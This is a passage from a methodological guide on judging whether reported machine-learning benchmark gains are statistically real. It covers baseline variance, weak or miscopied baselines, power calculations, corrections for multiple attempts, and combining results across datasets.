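Even the 5% in the table holds only if the baseline's true accuracy is exactly 80.0%. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that a published score is one draw from the range of scores a method can produce, so training the model again may give a quite different score.

Suppose the earlier paper trained its baseline once, on the same frozen split, and the baseline's accuracy varies from seed to seed as much as the new method's. The difference between a mean of K runs and one single run then has variance $s^2/K + s^2$, and the test becomes

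$$t = \frac{\bar{x}-b}{s\sqrt{1+1/K}}.$$

For the five seeds, the standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.62 points, t falls from 4.7 to 1.9, and p rises from 0.009 to 0.13. More runs of the new method would barely help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the baseline's single run. These figures don't include any error from the choice of test sentences.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to single runs of two models, where the variance of the difference is $2s^2$. Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. The paper estimated $s$ from five runs and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to differ significantly. The threshold was 0.008 on one benchmark and 0.09 on another, so a gap of 0.005 would not be significant on either.

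The variation between seeds can exceed the error from the choice of test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained the same model with different seeds and tested it on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items. The choice of items gives an error of about 3.4 points either way, which the paper describes as smaller than the variation between seeds.

If the earlier paper gives a standard deviation and a number of runs, Welch's t-test can include them. It divides the gap between the two means by $\sqrt{s_1^2/K_1+s_2^2/K_2}$. If the baseline was 80.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five seeds, comparing it with the new method's five seeds gives t ≈ 3.0 and p ≈ 0.02, instead of the one-sample test's 0.009. Welch's test only covers what varied between the runs, so when both methods ran on one split, it still leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences.

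The published figure may also come from a different kind of split, which can shift a comparison by more than the claimed gain. Sometimes readers can't tell which split was used. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) compares its method with two earlier papers on the same small datasets, neither of which fully explains how it separated validation and test data. One of the earlier papers also reports an average F-score of 0.45, which doesn't match the average of its scores for the individual categories. The new method's best score was 0.38, so it beats that baseline only if the published average is wrong.

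### How often baselines are too low

Random errors can raise or lower a baseline's score, but insufficient tuning always lowers it. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than a competitor's. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two replication projects that found this pattern. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving language models' reasoning. They found no improvement, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier work had. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 76 papers that claimed machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 had understated how well the standard methods perform.

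The largest count comes from graph machine learning, which deals with linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the better published score would have moved the method at least halfway to the best known result on that dataset.

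These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The best of many published scores for a method is partly due to luck. If neither paper reported a standard deviation, Ritzert counted any difference as significant. The extraction may also have mixed results from different evaluation procedures. Still, the rate was lower for a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, which suggests that many authors didn't know a better value existed.

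Looking up the best published value is a quick first check. The value is still inexact, and a researcher who always copies the highest score will sometimes copy the result of a lucky run.

### An audit of papers that combine graphs and language models

In October 2026, Podstawski's *Big Claims, Small Margins* tested how well reported gains hold up against simple baselines. It covers methods that use large language models to classify linked texts, for example to predict the topic of each paper in a citation network. These methods are expensive to run, and their papers routinely report record accuracy.

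The audit took these steps:

1. Recover the splits of three recent studies. Two had released them, and Podstawski rebuilt those of the third from seeds in its code. Together they gave 24 tasks, each a dataset with a particular kind of split.
2. Tune four cheap baselines with 50 trials each, using only validation data to choose the settings.
3. Run each baseline ten times per task for the two studies with released splits and four times for the other.
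4. Compare the mean with the highest one that the original paper reports for any method based on a language model in the same setting, using Welch's t-test with a correction for the number of tests.

All four baselines use only the texts, the links and the training labels. The first is logistic regression on word frequencies, and the second is a small neural network on embeddings from an existing text model. Neither uses the links. The third adds the word frequencies of linked texts. The fourth, Correct & Smooth, adjusts the first baseline's predictions using the known labels of linked items.

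| Baseline | Median gap to the published result (points) | Within 3 points or better (of 24 tasks) | Published result significantly higher (of 22) | Baseline significantly higher (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 5.5 | 3 | 17 | 1 |
| Word frequencies, with linked texts | 3.0 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct & Smooth | 2.3 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Neural network on embeddings | 2.8 | 12 | 10 | 1 |

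Some published gains are clearly real. On a dataset of Reddit users, the best language-model method beat Correct & Smooth by almost 11 points. On many other tasks the lead was only a few points, and on an Amazon dataset the best language-model method reached 52.3%, behind logistic regression on word frequencies at 55.2%.

The comparison puts the baselines at a disadvantage, because each published result is the best of several methods on the test set. On the other hand, the paper discloses that Podstawski chose these four baselines only after looking at interim results. The audit tests only the published claims, because it didn't rerun the language-model methods.

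On 12 of the 24 tasks, all runs used one fixed split, so the significance tests ignore the error from the choice of test items, as Podstawski points out. The five seeds on a frozen split have the same weakness. One study's training script refers to ten splits, but these are ten seeds on a single split. Two tasks could not be tested because the original paper gave no standard deviation.

The audit also shows how unreliable a copied number can be. On one shared split of medical papers, a method called LLaGA scored 95.0% in its own paper and 90.3% in another. GraphGPT scored 94.2% in one paper and 81.8% in another. The papers may have used different text features, but this can't be determined from their descriptions. Either way, a researcher who copied the lower figure could report a large gain without having improved anything. Copying can also go undisclosed. In one paper, all 32 baseline scores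 in part of the main table were identical to those in an earlier paper, and Podstawski found no statement acknowledging this.

A published number can also be wrong because of an error in the code. One paper concluded that text alone reveals little about the topics in Cora, a citation dataset, after its text-only models scored about 29%. Its released code matched most texts with the wrong papers' labels. Podstawski reproduced the mistake with logistic regression and got 29.1% accuracy, compared with 80.9% with the correct labels. It isn't known whether the published figure came from this version of the code, but anyone who used it as a baseline would have found it easy to beat.

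Choosing settings by their test scores, which the audit found in one of the three studies, had a smaller effect. In a reconstruction, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. That is small compared with a 12-point discrepancy, but not compared with a 1.2-point gain.

### When the test is sound

The one-sample t-test works when the number being tested against is a constant with no measurement error. For example, researchers can run both methods, take the difference on each independent test example or dataset, and test the null hypothesis that the mean difference is zero. With b = 0, the formula is identical to that of the paired t-test.

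The differences must still be independent. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) gives an example with 20,343 test examples, each one second of video of laboratory mice. They came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a clip, so Williams averaged within each combination and tested 176 differences.

The same example shows that a sound test can't make up for a weak baseline. Logistic regression beat a support vector machine, another type of classifier, with t = 7.06 on the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct answers. Support vector machines are known to produce poor probabilities unless their output is rescaled. After rescaling every classifier's output in the same way, Williams could no longer conclude that the two were practically different.

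The test can also be sound for gains on several independent datasets. Running both methods on six datasets gives six differences in score, and the test compares their mean with zero. Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that repeated splits within each dataset are not a problem here, because they only make that dataset's score more reliable.

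Xiong, Yeap and Ban (2026), in *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe*, give an example from April 2026. They compared a new classifier for linked items with several baselines, which they ran again on the same ten random splits of each dataset. The gains over the strongest baseline were:

| Dataset | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers | 1.87 |
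| Amazon-Photo | 0.39 |
| Chameleon | 0.92 |
| Cornell | 2.97 |
| Texas | 1.99 |
| Wisconsin | 0.98 |

The mean is 1.52 points and the standard deviation is 0.94, so t = 1.52/(0.94/√6) ≈ 4.0 and p = 0.0105. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test and the sign test, which only counts how many gains are positive, both gave p = 0.0313. This is the smallest p-value either test can give for six datasets, because if each gain is equally likely to be positive or negative, all six have the same sign in 2 of 64 cases.

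Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test in this situation. The t-test assumes that gains on different datasets are comparable in size and, with few datasets, that they follow a normal distribution. One extreme dataset can also distort it. But the Wilcoxon test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a new image classifier for plant diseases beat six other networks with all five seeds. All six differences were significant under the t-test but none were under the Wilcoxon test, because its smallest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625.

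The six datasets in Xiong and colleagues' test are not fully independent. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin all come from one collection of university web pages, and the two Amazon datasets come from one source. Averaging the gains within each source leaves three values (1.13, 0.92 and 1.98), and a one-sample t-test on them gives t ≈ 4.1 and p ≈ 0.054. This treatment is strict, because datasets from one source can still differ, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate dataset.

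The result also holds only against the baselines in the comparison. A reduced version of the new classifier that ignored the links scored 88.6% on Wisconsin, against 84.3% for the full method and 83.3% for the strongest baseline. Ritzert likewise found that on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, graph methods offer no benefit over a plain neural network that ignores the links.

A researcher who has published scores for many datasets can use the same test without rerunning the baselines, provided each gain comes from matching splits. Random error in the published scores adds to the spread of the gains, so the test accounts for it. The test can't correct for baselines that were all tuned too little, because that inflates the gain on every dataset.

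### What to do instead

For a single small dataset with a published baseline, researchers have several options. The best come first:

1. **Run the baseline again.** Retrain it on the same splits as the new method, with the same number of tuning trials, and use a paired test that allows for fold dependence. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) first reproduced each published baseline and compared the result with the original paper. Most came within the expected variation, and the study then used its own reproductions for all later comparisons. A large shortfall means that something is wrong with the reproduction or the paper, and it's best to find out which before claiming a gain.

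2. **Ask for the baseline's predictions.** If the authors still have them for the published test set, the researchers can train the new method on the matching training set and apply an exact McNemar test or a sign-flip test, without running the old method. A released model is useful for the same purpose, but only on its original test set. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) compared two versions of a model on newly drawn data and at first found a gain in accuracy and two large losses, none of which was real. In one task, 90.3% of the new validation examples had been in the older model's training data.

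3. **Recover the published split and add a cheap baseline.** The new method and a well-tuned simple method can then run on the same test examples, which allows a paired test between them. For the published score, *The MultiBERTs* recommends calculating a confidence interval for the new method and reporting where the score falls. The interval comes from drawing both seeds and test examples at random with replacement, thousands of times. For the five seeds on the frozen split it would run from roughly 76% to 87%, and the published 80.0% lies well inside. The paper advises reading such results cautiously, because they say nothing about how much the baseline varies.

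4. **Use the corrected one-sample test on resampled splits.** This is the fallback when nobody can recover the split but its type is known. The researchers should use the same type and add the baseline's own error. With fifty splits, the new method's standard error is 1.28 points. If the baseline was a single run on 200 sentences, its standard error is 2.8, and the two combine to √(1.28² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.1. The gain of 1.2 points then has a 95% interval from about −5 to 7 points. The two scores may share some sentences, so the true interval is probably a little narrower.

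5. **Report the two numbers without a test.** If the older paper doesn't say how it split the data or how many runs it made, no test can supply the missing information. It's still worth checking whether the published figure is possible. One run on 200 sentences can only give multiples of 0.5%, so a score of 80.3% must be an average or come from a test set of another size. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates such checks for several scores at once, including averages over folds. If the figure passes, the paper can give both scores and state that the splits may differ.

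## How small a gain a benchmark can show, and what many attempts do

A non-significant result on 200 test sentences may only mean that the test set is too small. Before training anything, researchers can do a power calculation to find how large a gain the test could detect.

### The smallest gain a paired test can detect

Suppose two fixed models answer the same n test questions. On each question, the difference between their scores is +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The differences then have a variance of about d (more precisely, d minus the square of the gain). The gain is the mean of these differences, so its standard error is about √(d/n).

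A gain is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short half the time. For a power of 80%, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest detectable gain g and the number of questions needed to detect a given gain are then

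$$g \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{g^2}.$$

In the McNemar example, the two models disagreed on 20 of 200 sentences, so d is 10% and the smallest detectable gain is 6.3 points. Detecting a gain of 1.2 points would take about 5,400 sentences. With 200 sentences, a true gain of that size would give a significant result only about 8% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gain.

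| Test examples | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A pilot run gives an estimate of d. Without one, d can be estimated from Wang's rule of thumb that, for language models, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1−p), where p is the accuracy of one model. At 80% accuracy, d is about 16%, and detecting the 1.2-point gain would need 8,700 sentences.

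Similar models disagree on fewer items, which makes smaller gains detectable, but on a small benchmark the detectable gain may still be too large. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 test items and uses the stricter 1% level, for which the factor is 3.42 instead of 2.8. Pairs of its top five systems disagree on only 3.6% of the items on average. The smallest detectable gain is then 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between any two of the five, 2.8 points.

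The formula is too optimistic when there are very few disagreements. An exact test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level, and if there are exactly six, they must all be in the same direction. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this to a benchmark of 60 tasks, where six tasks are ten percentage points. A method that fixed 5% of tasks on average and broke none would reach significance only 7.9% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 157 tasks.

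Averaging repeated answers also makes smaller gains detectable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example of Miller's in which averaging cut the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Standard power calculators are easy to misuse for paired comparisons. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose answers have a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 questions. The program G*Power returns 736, the number for each of two separate test sets. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the number needed. Multiplying the total for both sets, 1,472, by 0.7 gives about the right answer.

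### How related examples shrink the test set

The formula assumes independent examples. If the examples come in groups of m, and the differences within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

The invented passages have four sentences each. With a within-passage correlation of r = 0.3, the 200 test sentences are equivalent to 105 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gain rises from 6.3 to 8.6 points. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 50, and the smallest detectable gain is 12.5 points.

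Here r describes the differences between the models, so it can be near zero even when whole passages are easy or hard. If both models get every question about a passage wrong, the difference between them is zero on each of those questions. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, tested language models on a benchmark with three questions about each video. Allowing for the grouping of questions by video raised the standard errors by at most 2%.

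Even a small r can greatly reduce the effective number of questions when the groups are large. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, r was only 0.036, but this makes the 12,032 questions equivalent to about 380 independent ones. Detecting the 6.6-point gap between these two models would take 432 independent questions, but it takes 13,621 when they are grouped like this. Correcting for the grouping raised the number of gaps between neighbours that were too small for the benchmark to detect from four of nine to six. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, so a reader who cares only about those 14 can leave it out.

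### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

In 2020 Dallas Card and colleagues argued that experiments in language processing routinely have too little statistical power. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) makes the same argument about comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. Kotawala checked 40 pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found 11 gaps too small for the test sets to detect reliably. These included all seven gaps of two points or less and four of the ten between two and five points, but none of the larger ones.

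Kotawala's criterion is stricter than statistical significance. If the measured gap equals the true one, a p-value of 0.05 means the test set has only about half the examples needed for 80% power, since (1.96/2.8)² ≈ 0.49. The gap would then be significant on another test set of the same size only half the time.

Low power also distorts significant results. On 200 invented sentences with d = 10%, a gain must measure at least 4.4 points to be significant. If the true gain is 1.2 points, every significant gain is at least 3.7 times the true one, and the average is 5.4 points. About one significant result in 13 would favour the baseline. At 80% power the distortion is small, and the average significant gain is only about an eighth too large. Readers who see a surprisingly large gain on a small test set should expect the true gain to be smaller.

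In Lin's comparison, such a gain shrank when more questions were used. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long videos from a few frames, and Lin tested whether picking relevant frames works better than spacing them evenly. With a single frame and 200 questions, picking relevant frames scored 10.0 points higher (p = 0.009). On all 900 questions, the gain was 2.7 points (p = 0.13). Most of the earlier gain came from a weak baseline, which used the first frame of each video. Using the middle frame instead scored 5.1 points higher.

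Lin compared four gains on the 200 and the 900 questions, using eight frames. Three were 1.6 to 3.8 times larger on the smaller set, and the fourth changed sign. Tuning could explain part of this, because Lin had developed the method on those 200 questions. But Lin also took the full results for a method that was 1.2 points ahead on all 900 questions and drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from them. The method was behind in 35.8% of those sets. Lin calculated that 200 questions are enough to reliably detect gains of 8 to 10 points, while papers in this field claim gains of 1 to 5 points.

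### Reporting the best of several attempts

Researchers rarely try only one version of a method. They may try several prompts, seeds, splits or metrics, and each attempt is another chance for a false positive. If m independent tests each have a 5% false positive rate and no real difference exists, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^m.$$

The table gives this chance and the average best gain among m variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline. It assumes 200 test sentences, d = 10% and independent attempts.

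| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | Corrected threshold for p | Average best gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.00125 | 4.8 |

The best of five useless variants would lead the baseline by 2.6 points on average, more than twice the gain in the running example. Variants of one method usually get many of the same sentences right, so in practice the figures would be lower. Half of the false positives favour the baseline, so a researcher who looks only for gains would find at least one false gain in 20 attempts about 40% of the time.

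Picking the best seed inflates a score in the same way. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in an earlier example, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above their mean.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It is valid whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's version is never less powerful:

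1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is above its threshold. Only those before it are significant.

Both corrections reduce power. With ten attempts, the invented dataset would need about 9,200 sentences instead of 5,400 to detect the 1.2-point gain. Arawjo considers Bonferroni too conservative when the comparisons share test items, because the results are then strongly related, so the chance of a false positive is lower than the formula implies.

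The count m has to include every attempt, even those left out of the paper, and readers can't check it. It is therefore better to choose among the variants on validation data and test only the winner, because a single test needs no correction.

### Selecting on a small validation set

A variant chosen on a small validation set can still be no better. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied language models that check clinical notes for missing facts. Each model scored a complete note and a copy with one fact removed. They measured how often the incomplete copy got the lower score, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

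An automatic optimiser rewrote two prompts, one that checks a note fact by fact and one that scores the whole note. For each prompt, it ran for 15 rounds, learning from 45 consultations and selecting the best version on 20 others. Fox and colleagues then tested each selected version on 47 consultations that the optimiser had never used.

| Prompt | Gain on the 20 selection consultations (points) | Gain on the 47 held-out consultations (points) |
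|---|---|---|
| Checks each fact | +5.2 | −2.3 |
| Scores the whole note | +7.3 | +0.4 |

Neither gain was statistically significant, even on the selection set (p = 0.23 and 0.68). The original whole-note prompt scored 53.1%, 62.2% and 64.9% in three identical runs on the held-out notes, so rerunning it changed the score by more than the optimiser did.

On another measure, the whole-note prompt showed a far more convincing gain on the selection set, but the result reversed on the held-out notes. At a similar rate of false alarms, the optimised prompt caught 12 of the 48 omissions in the selection set and the original caught one (p < 0.001). On the held-out notes, the optimised prompt caught 11 of 131 omissions and the original caught 17. The held-out run averaged eight answers per note instead of one, which may explain part of the reversal.

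Optimising prompts may still be useful, because the searches behind these results didn't let the model reason before answering. The score of one prompt from an earlier search rose from 54.6% to 66.9% on the held-out notes when the model could reason first.

### Measuring the gains of an unchanged model

Some statistics show a gain even when nothing has changed, and a formula may not give the size of this false gain. Researchers can measure it by putting the baseline through the whole comparison as if it were the new method.

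*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) compared an untrained model with itself to test claims that language models can improve by training on their own answers. Earlier work had counted a problem as newly learned if the original model failed every attempt and the trained one solved it at least once. With 128 attempts per problem, this method counted 7 of 25 competition problems as newly learned by an untrained copy of the model, which had solved each of the seven only once, by chance. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the average rate was 17.6%. The self-trained models' rates of 17% to 36% were within the range that the untrained model produced.

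Xu and colleagues replaced the count with a significance test for each problem. Of 660 tests on the untrained model, 13 were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple testing, and none were afterward. The corrected tests still detected real improvement. A model trained on a stronger model's answers improved significantly on 33 to 37 of 60 problems, depending on the seed, and one trained on its own majority answers improved on 4 to 19.

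A single run of this check is not enough. When two lucky answers were required instead of one, the untrained model's rate at first appeared to be zero, but over all 110 comparisons it was 5.8%. For a small text benchmark, the equivalent is to compare the baseline with itself several times, using new seeds and the same tuning budget. If the baseline often beats itself by a point, a new method's gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence that the method is better.

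### Repeating the whole search on new splits

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) tests an automatic improvement loop in which a language model diagnoses errors in answering questions about long chat histories and proposes changes, mostly to the prompt. In June 2026, Nakajima ran the loop from scratch on five random splits of a 500-question benchmark, with 50 questions for developing changes and 100 held out.

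| Split | Gain on 100 held-out questions (points) | p (McNemar) | Changes adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | 0.039 | 1 |
| 2 | +6 | 0.109 | 2 |
| 3 | +5 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 4 | +10 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 5 | +1 | 1.000 | 6 |

Two of the five gains are significant when tested individually. With five tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and only one gain meets it. Holm's method gives the same result. Adding up all five splits gives 43 questions newly right and 13 newly wrong (p ≈ 0.00007), but this counts some questions several times. Nakajima therefore treats the pooled figure as descriptive and relies mainly on the fact that all five gains are positive.

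That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The loop adopted a change only if it did not lower the score on the same 100 held-out questions used for the final result, so that result was unlikely to show a clear loss. The bias from reusing these questions is probably small, because the check rejected only two of the 44 proposed changes. Testing on a third set of questions that the loop never used would have avoided it.

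### Combining several datasets

A researcher who cannot collect 5,400 sentences for one task may be able to test the method on many small datasets. Each dataset then counts as one observation, as in the six-dataset example. Pooling all the test examples would let the largest dataset dominate and ignore how much the gain varies between datasets.

Demšar advises against counting only the datasets on which a gain is significant. Most real gains on small datasets are not significant, so this count discards most of the evidence. If a method gains about one point on each of eight unrelated datasets, a two-sided sign test across all eight gives p ≈ 0.008, even if no single gain is significant.

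The power formula also works with datasets as the unit. If each dataset has 200 test examples and d = 10%, chance alone gives the measured gains a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the true gain also varies somewhat between datasets, the total standard deviation might be 2.5 points. Detecting an average gain of 1.2 points would then take about (2.8 × 2.5/1.2)² ≈ 34 datasets. Few papers use that many, but six or eight are enough to detect an average gain of three points.

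For more than two methods, Demšar proposes ranking them on each dataset, averaging the ranks, and first running a Friedman test, which checks whether all the methods could be equally good. If they could not, two methods differ significantly when their average ranks are further apart than

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets and q comes from a table. For five methods on ten datasets, q is 2.73 and the ranks must differ by 1.9, nearly half of the largest possible difference. The average ranks of two methods also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Wilcoxon tests on each pair, with Holm's correction, avoid this and suit a paper that only needs to compare its new method with each baseline.

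Researchers should choose their datasets before they see any scores. A method that is no better than its baseline will still beat it on about half of them, and a paper that reports only those datasets is again reporting the best of several attempts.
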